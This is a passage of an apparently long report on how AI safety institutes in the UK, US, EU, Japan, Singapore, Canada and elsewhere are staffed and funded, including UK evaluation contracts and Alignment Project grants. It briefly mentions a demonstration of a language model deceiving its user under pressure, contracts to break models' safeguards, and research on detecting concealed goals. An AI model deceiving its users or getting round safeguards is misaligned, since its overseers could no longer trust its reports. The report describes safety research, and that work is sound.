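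The governments that created the UK and US institutes both left office within about fourteen months of the institutes' opening. After its first change of government, the UK institute had a promise of £240 million and funding until 2030. The US institute's budget stayed at $10 million after its own change of government, and its staff spent the following weeks waiting to find out whether most of them would be dismissed.

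Political differences explain some of this. Labour did not object to the institute it inherited, while Trump had campaigned against much of Biden's AI policy. But American staff were also more exposed to dismissal because most were on probation when Trump took office. If the election had come two years later, many would have had stronger job protection.

At first, the political damage at the US institute was mostly to its leadership. Biden's director left within weeks of the inauguration, and the White House removed Burns, but researchers seem to have continued testing models throughout. British researchers have not been fully protected from politics either, since a new prime minister broke up their parent department in July 2026. Their institute had an interim director for a year, but no minister is known to have removed a director over a previous employer.

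Obernolte's bill would give US CAISI a basis in law, which might help it attract talent, according to Transformer. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. A law would offer recruits more stability, as would the statutory footing that Labour planned for the UK institute. But it might not have kept Burns in the job unless Congress had also limited the administration's power to remove the director.

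## Staffing at the EU AI Office and the institutes of Asia, Canada and Australia

Unlike the UK and US institutes, the European Union's AI Office has a basis in law. It enforces the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and covers general-purpose AI models. The office still found it hard to hire researchers. When it gained the power to fine the makers of these models in August 2026, its AI safety unit had about 37 people, while the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff.

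Japan and Singapore avoided much of the hiring problem. Japan borrowed people for its institute from existing public bodies, and Singapore used a research centre that it had been funding since 2022. Both arrangements were quicker than recruiting a new team, but they created fewer new jobs for AI safety researchers.

### Hiring people to enforce a law

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It took on the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced their international network of such institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the office as the only body in the network with regulatory powers and as not really an AI safety institute.

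The main difference for a recruit is the work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for applicants, includes designing and running model evaluations among the technology specialists' tasks. They may also join lawyers on "case teams" that investigate companies for breaking the Act. The call lists ten technical specialities. Safety specialists might know how to interpret a model's inner workings or break its safeguards, and the Commission also wanted auditors, chip experts, forecasters and social scientists who run surveys.

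The office's enforcement powers were also a selling point. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, advertised the first jobs in March 2024 in *The AI Office is hiring*, which told applicants that the office's powers would not depend on "the grace of private corporations". British and American testers see unreleased models because companies let them, but since August 2026 officials in Brussels have been able to demand access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

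### Contracts and pay

Applicants to the first call needed only a master's degree in a relevant field and one year of technical work. ERA Portal Austria (2024) reported that the office also wanted proven technical experience in AI, but that experience of evaluating models was only an advantage. A strong recent graduate could therefore apply, which was sensible when few Europeans had tested a frontier model professionally.

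The Commission hires most of these specialists as contract agents, on one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total. This offers less security at first than the UK institute's 24-month appointments, but the job can last much longer. For some posts, the Commission hires "temporary agents" instead. The European Commission (2025) advertised one such job in the AI Office's regulation unit at grades AD5 to AD12, which range from junior to very senior officials.

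The Future of Life Institute's page gave three examples of monthly pay after tax. A specialist with two years of experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180. With more than five years of experience, the same person would get €490 more, or €4,670, and having two children under six would add another €1,500, bringing the total to €6,170.

This scale suited parents better than ambitious young researchers. Over a year, the childless specialist with more than five years of experience would take home about €56,000. A UK institute researcher on £90,000, the middle of Level 4 in 2026, keeps about £63,000 before pension contributions, or very roughly €72,000. The parent in Brussels, at about €74,000, would do slightly better than that. (The Brussels figures are two years older, so the gap for people without children may have narrowed.)

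Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left the Commission little room to compete with private employers. The Commission seems to have found no equivalent of the UK institute's technical talent allowance.

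### Nationality rules and slow hiring

Only EU citizens can take these jobs, whereas the UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. Recruits must also know a second EU language and pass the Commission's standard selection test, a computer-based multiple-choice exam, although they can apply before taking it.

The rule excludes many of the people who already do this work. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality was "very small", and that those in demand often moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The office also faced pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule required this, but even an informal preference could slow the search for a specialist, such as someone who knows how to test a model for dangerous biological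 knowledge, because there may be only a handful of candidates.

Hiring at the EU AI Office took months. The deadline for the first call was 27 March 2024, and the Future of Life Institute expected interviews to run from late spring until autumn. In December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described the March applicants as still "undergoing recruitment". Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The Commission hired 27 technology specialists from two rounds in March and July 2024.

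The AI Office hired some people well suited to AI safety work. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford and the RAND Corporation, and Simon Möller came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the UK institute for Brussels. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by July 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting.

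The senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported Matthieu Delescluse's appointment. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the office, ran the unit in the meantime. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but he had not worked directly on AI safety. He might still be a good choice for a unit that has to get decisions through the Commission. The UK taskforce also chose a civil servant, Oliver Ilott, to run its daily work, but well-known researchers were working alongside him within months.

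### Planned and actual numbers

In May 2024 the Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it opened the following month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, put the number at about 85 that December. He added that only about 30 of them were working on the Act, although the Commission had promised 80 extra people for that work a year earlier.

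The office reached 140 staff about two years late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave that number in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* before enforcement began in August 2026. The office's web page, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, still listed "more than 125", the same number as in Transformer's article from autumn 2025. The Commission had updated the page after May 2026, so it probably left the old number there by oversight.

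Three accounts of the two enforcement units appeared within days of each other in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and tportal differ by one person on the size of the unit that supervises the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts that unit and the regulation unit at 71 people combined.

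| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 140 | Whole office, planned for June 2024 | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | Over 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| 2026, before August | Over 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
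| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI safety unit | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | 37 | AI safety unit | tportal |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | AI safety and regulation units | Politis |
| 2027 | About 40 | New contract posts, planned | European Commission |

Virkkunen's count of "over 40" for the safety unit is higher than both July figures. A few people may have left between her reply and the end of July, or she may have included trainees or national officials on loan whom the journalists left out. Either way, the unit was not growing quickly in the months before its powers began.

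AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the AI Office as expanding by "an additional 38 people" who were about to start monitoring companies. No other account reports 38 people joining that week. The reporter may have mistaken the existing safety unit for a new team, or may have meant the posts planned for 2027.

In autumn 2025 the Commission also wanted 35 more people by the end of the year, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan for another 53. The 40 posts for 2027 depend on that year's budget and include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. If all 40 are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 staff, little more than half of the 200 that Voss wanted by the end of 2025. The policy organisation Pour Demain set a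 lower goal in a report, of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The office's total headcount also overstates how many jobs it created, because the Commission built it partly from existing teams and budgets. Several of the office's six units deal with subjects such as robotics, health and support for European AI companies. The 27 technology specialists and the staff of the safety unit are better guides to the number of new technical posts, though the two groups overlap.

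### Readiness in August 2026

When its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, the safety unit had enough people to question companies but probably too few to check many of the answers with its own tests. Virkkunen had told the parliamentarian that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. In a unit of 37, that means at least 19 people. They had to supervise OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, among others. An even split among these five companies alone would have given each about four specialists, who would have had to understand cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

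The Act makes this more manageable than it would be for the UK institute, because developers must assess the risks of their own models. The unit has to judge whether they have done so properly, which takes fewer people than designing every test. But an official who has never run such a test may not notice what is missing from a company's account of one. Outsiders can't easily judge how much testing experience the unit has, since the Commission does not name most of the unit's experts.

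The staff at least had a year to practise before the European Commission could punish developers for breaking the rules. Developers had to comply from August 2025, and during the following year the Commission held technical discussions with them about how they assessed and reduced risks.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some requests, the office asked developers about safety, security and independent evaluations of their models. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

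The EU AI Office needs researchers to judge whether a company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, though a lawyer can check whether the company has published a summary. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of the model, which would demand much more of its technical staff than sending letters did.

The office can also call on outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, would be the office's lead scientific adviser. Applications for the job had closed about 19 months earlier, in December 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the office is also advised by a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who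 serve two-year terms. The panel is larger than the safety unit, but it had only recently met for the first time, and the office cannot assign its members to a case for six months as it could its own employees.

### Japan's borrowed staff

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, groups it with the UK and US institutes because all three are technical government bodies, but Japan staffed its institute quite differently from the other two.

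The Japanese institute's secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five related organisations, according to Japan AISI (2026). This arrangement gave the institute offices, administrators and a supply of officials from the start.

The Cabinet Office of Japan counted 31 people at the country's AI Safety Institute in a table prepared in or after September 2025. The total includes people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, a national research institute, so it doesn't show how much working time the institute has. If 20 of the 31 gave it half their time, it would have the equivalent of 21 full-time staff. The table also doesn't separate technical staff from administrators.

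The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also a managing executive officer and group chief data officer at SOMPO Holdings, a Japanese insurance company. The Cabinet Office presents the institute as a neutral third party, but an executive of a company that uses AI has some interest in what the institute recommends. Still, an insurer doesn't build frontier models, so the conflict is milder than if she worked for a company whose models the institute tests.

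The same table lists ¥380 million for the institute from Japan's supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year, which is about $2.5 million, or 3% of the UK institute's annual funding. The real gap may be smaller, because other bodies presumably pay some of the salaries and the institute may have other income. The money and staff were suited to modest tasks. The Cabinet Office listed the institute's main achievements as including guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, and a leading part in the international network's joint tests.

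Officials were not satisfied with this. The Cabinet Office described the institute's budget and workforce as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. This is clearly true of the UK institute, which is listed in the table with about 200 staff, 90 of them experts, and a target of 300. The claim is less convincing for American staff numbers, since US CAISI probably had only 30 to 60 people in mid-2026.

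A draft government plan of December 2025 called for the institute to double its staff of roughly 30 "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The prime minister has since indicated that the goal is to match the UK's 200 or so, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. Japan could perhaps borrow another 30 people, but borrowing 170 would leave serious gaps at IPA and RIKEN. The institute would almost certainly have to recruit instead, competing with the companies and paying salaries that Japanese public bodies may not be used to.

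France also relied on people who already worked for the state. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, listed an AI evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and the Laboratory for Metrology and Testing. It called the centre's funding "unclear" and gave no staff number. INESIA, which France set up in early 2025, coordinates these two bodies and others, including the government's cyber security agency, but is not a separate legal organisation. Its researchers can therefore evaluate AI models without changing employers, and a staff total for INESIA would mostly count jobs that already existed.

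### Research from universities and national laboratories

Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022 with S$50 million (about $37 million), and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. The university already had the laboratories and researchers, so the government could have an institute without first recruiting scientists into the civil service.

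The Centre for Future Generations thought Singapore's approach had worked well. Like the EU, Singapore had adapted an existing organisation, but by 2024 it had red-teamed a frontier model while the EU was still looking for a head of its safety unit. The think tank also said the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's media and technology regulator had recently set up, gave the country more flexibility.

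In 2022, the S$50 million paid for research jobs in digital trust generally. The centre's new title two years later did not by itself add researchers or make everyone there an expert on frontier models. One of the institute's three areas of work is showing people where and how AI-generated content was made, which suits a digital trust laboratory but differs from testing whether a model would deceive its operators. The think tank did not know how much of the original money was left and did not report how many researchers the centre had.

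Canada chose to pay for new research. Its 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute, funding that the Centre for Future Generations described as modest but stable. That is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, somewhat less than the US institute's budget. The industry department runs the institute, but much of the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR, which funds David Krueger's chair, supports projects by university researchers, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on questions the government sets.

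A grant of this kind can create a job or fund an existing one. A professor in Toronto might use it to hire a postdoctoral researcher to work on detecting deception in language models, which would add a post to the field. If she uses it to continue her existing work, the government gains a research project but the field does not grow. Similarly, the National Research Council can hire for the new work or move its own scientists onto it.

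| | Host | Funding | Staff | Main source of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Over 140; about 37 in the safety unit | New employees and existing officials |
| Japan | IPA | ¥380 million, supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | 31, including concurrent posts | Existing public bodies |
| France | Inria and the Laboratory for Metrology and Testing, in 2024 | Unclear | Not given | Existing public bodies |
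| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million to set up, 2022 | Not given | A university centre |
| Canada | Industry department | C$50 million, 2024 to 2029 | Not given | Universities and a national laboratory |

The funding figures in the table, except Japan's, come from the Centre for Future Generations. They cover different periods and purposes, so they do not show what each institute can spend on researchers in a year.

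### South Korea, India, Australia and China

The Centre for Future Generations left South Korea and Australia out of its 2024 comparison because neither had announced much detail. Both have since opened institutes. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory, an arrangement similar to the American one at NIST. A laboratory that large can supply engineers immediately, so the institute's posts may be a mix of new jobs and renamed existing ones.

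Australia put its institute in the industry department. This is the closest of the four to the British model, because the department does not run an AI laboratory and so has few frontier researchers to reassign. It will have to hire them, borrow them or buy their work.

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that India was still holding public consultations on an institute in October 2024. Early in 2025, India settled on a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre sits in government while universities and other partners do the research. As in Canada, the effect on jobs depends on whom the partners hire with the money.

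China is not in the international network of AI safety institutes. Its nearest equivalent to an institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is an alliance of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. A researcher at Tsinghua University can represent the association abroad while remaining a Tsinghua employee. Very few of the people who work on AI safety at the member organisations would owe their jobs to the association, so counting them all would greatly overstate its hiring.

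This evidence is too thin to rank the four by budget or technical staff, but each institute's design suggests how to interpret its headcount. Australia's would probably consist mostly of government employees, while India's or China's could include hundreds of academics who spend a few hours a month on institute work.

### Speed, independence and expertise

Borrowing staff gets an institute started fastest. Japan had an institute within three months of the Bletchley summit, while the EU took about two years to reach the number of staff it had planned to have on its first day. Recruitment can be quicker, as it was at the UK taskforce, but a government that keeps strict rules on pay and nationality may get more work done in the first year by borrowing staff.

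Borrowed staff are hard to keep, however. Their careers depend on the body that lent them, which can call them back when it needs them. An official who expects to return to a ministry that promotes the AI industry may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing test result. Employees of a new institute have less divided loyalties. But a hostile government can dismiss them more easily, as American staff on probation found in 2025.

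University researchers are better protected from ministers because they have another employer and expect to publish. A minister who dislikes a finding cannot dismiss the professor who made it. The government can decline to renew the grant, but that usually takes years to have an effect. Companies also fund university research, so a government that wants independent work has to check who else funds the laboratory.

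The drawback is that a company willing to show an unreleased model to ten government testers under strict conditions may refuse to show it to a university department. Few academics have the security clearance to study how a model might help someone build a weapon. They are better placed to invent methods, such as a new way to detect a concealed goal, using models anyone can download. Somebody inside government then has to apply those methods to the newest models, so Canada and Singapore still need some technical employees of their own.

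## Researchers paid through the UK institute's contracts and grants

The UK institute also pays researchers it does not employ. It buys tests of AI models from companies and nonprofits, and it gives grants to universities and research groups. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, raised £27 million, enough to employ about 180 researchers for a year. Much of that money came from outside the British government, including companies whose models the institute tests.

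### From four partners to more than 20

In September 2023 the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had four partners: ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce planned to work with ARC Evals on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley Park summit. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits was to lead a study of what frontier models might mean for cyber security.

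By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners. The new ones included Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risks, and two British AI companies, Faculty and Advai. RAND and Redwood Research had also joined. The latest were Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for controlling access to data and models. In February 2024 Hogarth reported over 20 partners, among them Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. He wanted the institute to be a "hub" for safety work in companies and universities.

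The government paid at least four of the taskforce's 11 partners: Trail of Bits, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Apollo. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its founders to the taskforce. Some of the others may have helped for free because they wanted to influence the government's tests.

### What the institute paid for evaluations

The first contracts were short. Faculty signed one on 5 September 2023, two days before the taskforce's first report (DSIT, *AI Safety Research Services*, 2023). Trail of Bits signed one two weeks later that covered only the second and third months of its work (DSIT, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security*, 2023). Its next job was to test models' protections (DSIT, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024).

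DSIT soon had to extend some of this work. *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (DSIT, 2024) lists Gryphon Scientific's contract at £267,618, but within two months DSIT had raised it to about £392,000 for another four weeks of work. DSIT also raised Pattern Labs' first contract by half, from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

| Supplier | Work | Final amount | Source and date signed |
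|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | DSIT, 5 September 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | DSIT, 18 September 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Tests of protections | £255,600 | DSIT, 1 January 2024 |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | £235,084 | DSIT, 18 January 2024 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £392,487 | DSIT, 23 January 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations, safeguards and advice | £293,151 | DSIT, 9 February 2024 |
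| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | £155,012 | DSIT, 15 February 2024 |

The seven contracts came to about £2.2 million. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, that would pay for about 15 people working full-time for a year. A Level 4 researcher at the institute on a £90,000 salary costs roughly £117,000 with pension contributions and employer's tax, which leaves £33,000 for equipment, computing and administration. Specialist firms also need to make a profit, so they may have charged more like £250,000 per researcher, in which case the money would have covered about nine.

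If the work took eight months, it was equivalent to 13 to 22 people working full-time. The institute had 23 technical researchers of its own in February 2024, so outsiders may have done a large share of its early research. Five of the six suppliers had American addresses on at least one notice. The contracts therefore let the institute use researchers in the United States who might never have moved to London.

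DSIT awarded all seven contracts without competition, saying nobody else could supply the services. The reason may be that very few groups knew how to test frontier models in the months around the summit, or that officials were in a hurry and the rules let them skip competition, or both.

Later contracts attracted more bidders. According to DSIT, Deloitte, a large consultancy, won a £400,000 contract in July 2024 to test models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, against three other bidders. A year later, 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid to become a research partner on cyber attacks and autonomous AI, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). More groups could probably do this work by then, but the later contract was worth up to £5 million, which would have attracted more bidders anyway.

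### Spending that supports few researchers

Some of the institute's largest contracts pay for things other than researchers' work. In August 2025 DSIT agreed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits study participants (DSIT, 2025). The institute planned about 20 human uplift studies, averaging 200 participants for four hours each, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. The uplift studies alone would need about 16,000 hours of participants' time. Much of the £5 million presumably goes to the participants.

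Other money passed through intermediaries. In October 2024 DSIT gave the firm Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, but did not specify how much would reach the evaluators (DSIT, 2025). Two months later the consultancy Capgemini won a £1.9 million contract to act as a "strategic business partner" for just over three months. DSIT (2025) said the contract was partly meant to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", but Capgemini could have spent much of the money on its own consultants.

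The institute has also paid another organisation to recruit experts for it. The institute runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. DSIT explained that the institute needed a body that could "identify, source and recruit the experts" for the 2025/26 edition, and the institute chose Mila in Montreal. The contract in DSIT's *International Resource* lasted just under ten months. These experts are paid to work on a British government project but are not included in the institute's headcount.

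### Did Apollo Research and Pattern Labs hire?

In May 2024, a year after its launch, Apollo Research (2024) reported that the institute had contracted it to build tests of models' ability to deceive. While working for the institute, it had grown from seven to 15 full-time staff in about eight months.

The contract can explain only a little of that growth. Apollo had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, and it did not attribute the new jobs to either contract. The contract is probably the £155,012 one listed above under Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. Apollo had a fiscal sponsor at the time, an established nonprofit that handles a younger group's money and legal paperwork. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* does not mention Apollo, but the date and the work fit. If this was Apollo's contract, it would have covered one of the eight new people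 for about a year.

The government's attention may have helped Apollo more than its money did. At the Bletchley summit, Apollo showed officials and politicians a language model deceiving its user under pressure, and the BBC and Bloomberg covered the demonstration. The one-year-old organisation could cite this to donors as proof that governments wanted its work, though it still found raising money slower and harder than it had expected.

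Apollo hired another five full-time staff in the second half of 2024, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). By then it had income from contracts with governments and AI companies, but it did not say how much came from each. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Later that year it listed 27 members of technical staff. It was also developing tools to monitor AI agents, so its recent growth may have little to do with the British government.

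The payments to Pattern Labs are clear, but little is clear about the hiring. After its first contract ended in April 2024, the company won two more that ran from September 2024 to June 2025. Under one, DSIT paid £459,000 for tests of whether models could help with cyber attacks (DSIT, 2024). The other, worth £459,875, was for new ways to break models' safeguards and new defences against them. DSIT required the company to provide a research team that met one of the institute's researchers every week (DSIT, 2024).

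Together the three contracts were worth £1.2 million, enough to pay for about eight researcher-years at £150,000 each and to justify hiring. But according to the notices, nearly five months passed between the first contract and the next two, and a small company could not have kept eight researchers through that gap on the institute's money alone. Pattern Labs may have hired some people and moved others from work for different customers.

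Rethink Priorities won larger contracts. One, for £545,000, was for "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, according to DSIT (2025). Rethink Priorities' British arm then beat the 17 other bidders for the July 2025 research partnership, initially worth £2.5 million. That would pay for about 17 researcher-years, and the full £5 million for 33. DSIT did not specify which team would do the work, so neither contract is evidence of hiring at Apollo.

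### Grants of up to £200,000 and the Alignment Project

The institute specifies the work it pays for under a contract, whereas researchers propose the work funded by a grant. In October 2024 AISI invited universities, companies and civil society groups to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic" AI safety, which concerns the effects of AI on the institutions and infrastructure around it. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025, so the grants totalled at most £4 million if none exceeded the limit. A month earlier, DSIT (2025) published details of a separate Challenge Fund for experts around the world to work on gaps in the institute's research.

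The much bigger Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, started with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Besides the UK institute, the public funders were the Canadian and Australian institutes and two British research agencies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The other backers were research charities, philanthropic funds and investors, including CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

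OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding. The institute did not publish the other funders' shares in its announcement, so it is unclear how much British taxpayers contributed. OpenAI's money does not pay the people who test its models, but the institute would face an awkward choice if a critical test result put a fifth of its main grant scheme's funding at risk.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. These projects were in eight countries, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft and OpenAI fund UK AI alignment project*, and covered fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

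One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If the method works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from harmful behaviour.

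Like Canada's research funding, these grants can create new jobs or support existing ones, so the number of projects is a poor measure of hiring.

### How many researcher-years the grants buy

The first 60 projects may not have received the whole £27 million. In February 2026 the institute described the sum as "total funding available" and promised another round of applications that summer, which suggests it was keeping some back. On the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI later claimed that over £27 million had gone to over 60 projects in the first round. By then the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

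The institute may have given the first projects more than it had planned and had nothing left for a second round, or whoever updated the website may have confused the money raised with the money awarded. The £15 million available at the launch is a reasonable low estimate of the amount awarded, because AISI had planned to choose the projects in November 2025, three months before it announced the extra £12 million.

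| Funding | Amount | Researcher-years at £100,000 | At £150,000 | At £250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven early contracts | £2.2 million | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 systemic safety grants | At most £4 million | 40 | 27 | 16 |
| Alignment Project, money at launch | £15 million | 150 | 100 | 60 |
| Alignment Project, full amount | £27 million | 270 | 180 | 108 |

The lowest cost might be about right for a postdoctoral researcher at a British university, and the highest for a senior researcher in the United States. At £150,000 a year for each researcher, the Alignment Project would pay for 100 to 180 researcher-years. If projects last two years on average, that is 50 to 90 people at a time. The upper figure is not far below the number of technical staff at the institute itself.

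These estimates are probably too high. The project also offers computing, which leaves less money for salaries. If a quarter of the £27 million went on computing beyond the small amount already included in the £150,000, the total would fall from 180 researcher-years to 135. Some of the funders might also have paid for alignment research without the institute. OpenAI's £5.6 million accounts for 37 of the 180 researcher-years.

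Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The smallest would pay one researcher for four months, and the largest would pay a team of three for a little over two years. Grantees might have to pay salaries before the money arrives, because the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving progress reports. A university can easily wait, but a new nonprofit with little in the bank might have to turn down a grant or ask for the single advance payment that the institute makes in exceptional cases.

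### A customer that competes for staff

The institute can fund a nonprofit and also hire away its researchers. Its weekly meetings with contractors help it get better work from them, but also help it identify researchers it would like to hire. A 15-person group that lost one researcher to the institute would lose 7% of its staff. A £155,000 contract could pay for a replacement, who might take months to learn the job.

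Apollo's experience suggests that AI companies were a bigger threat to its hiring and retention than the institute was. In May 2024 it reported that some people it had wanted to hire or keep had taken jobs in industry, because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. It did not mention losing anyone to the institute. That December it still wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries", but all its first-choice candidates had accepted its offers in the previous six months. So, at least in 2024, Apollo could grow while the institute was hiring from the same small field.

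Apollo may have been luckier than most, since it specialised in something the institute wanted to buy. A nonprofit that did theoretical alignment research could lose people to the institute just as easily but had little to sell it. The contracts mostly paid for evaluations, and at the end of 2024 Apollo was looking for a large donor to support its team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

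The Alignment Project made the institute a possible funder for these groups too, but it is hard to sustain an organisation on a grant. Apollo wanted donors who would commit at least a million a year for the long term. The institute's largest grants totalled £1 million each, and anyone who used one to hire researchers in early 2026 could not count on a second round to keep paying them.

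## Where the recruits came from and where they went next

Of 24 institute recruits whose previous employer is publicly known, nine came from universities, five from AI companies and four from nonprofits. At least seven of the 24 kept another job while they worked for an institute, and several later went back to that job full-time. Geoffrey Irving, probably the UK institute's best-known recruit, gave up a job at Google DeepMind to join and left in 2026 to found a nonprofit.

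### Twenty-four documented moves

The table covers the UK and US institutes and the EU AI Office. It leaves out investors, such as Ian Hogarth, and officials who moved only between ordinary government departments, such as Oliver Ilott. Simon Möller is listed under "other technology firm" because he came from Google and it is unclear whether he worked on AI there.

| Came from | Name and post | Previous employer | Joined | What came next |
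|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Jade Leung, chief technology officer, UK | OpenAI | 2023 | Institute's vice-chair and part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, 2026 |
| AI company | Geoffrey Irving, research director, then chief scientist, UK | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Resolution, a nonprofit, 2026 |
| AI company | Pawan Mudigonda, research director, UK | Google DeepMind | By November 2026 | No departure known |
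| AI company | Wout Schellaert, AI Office staff, EU | OpenAI, as a contractor | 2025 | Left by July 2026; next job not known |
| AI company | Collin Burns, director, US | Anthropic | 2026 | Removed after four days; next job not known |
| Other technology firm | Alex Remedios, engineer, UK | His own consultancy | Not given | Anthropic fellowship, while still at the institute |
| Other technology firm | Simon Möller, AI Office staff, EU | Google | Not given | No departure known |
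| Nonprofit | Divya Siddarth, secondee, UK | Collective Intelligence Project | 2023 | Not known |
| Nonprofit | Saffron Huang, secondee, UK | Collective Intelligence Project | 2023 | Not known |
| Nonprofit | Rumman Chowdhury, research director, UK | Humane Intelligence | 2023 | Humane Intelligence and other projects, by 2024 |
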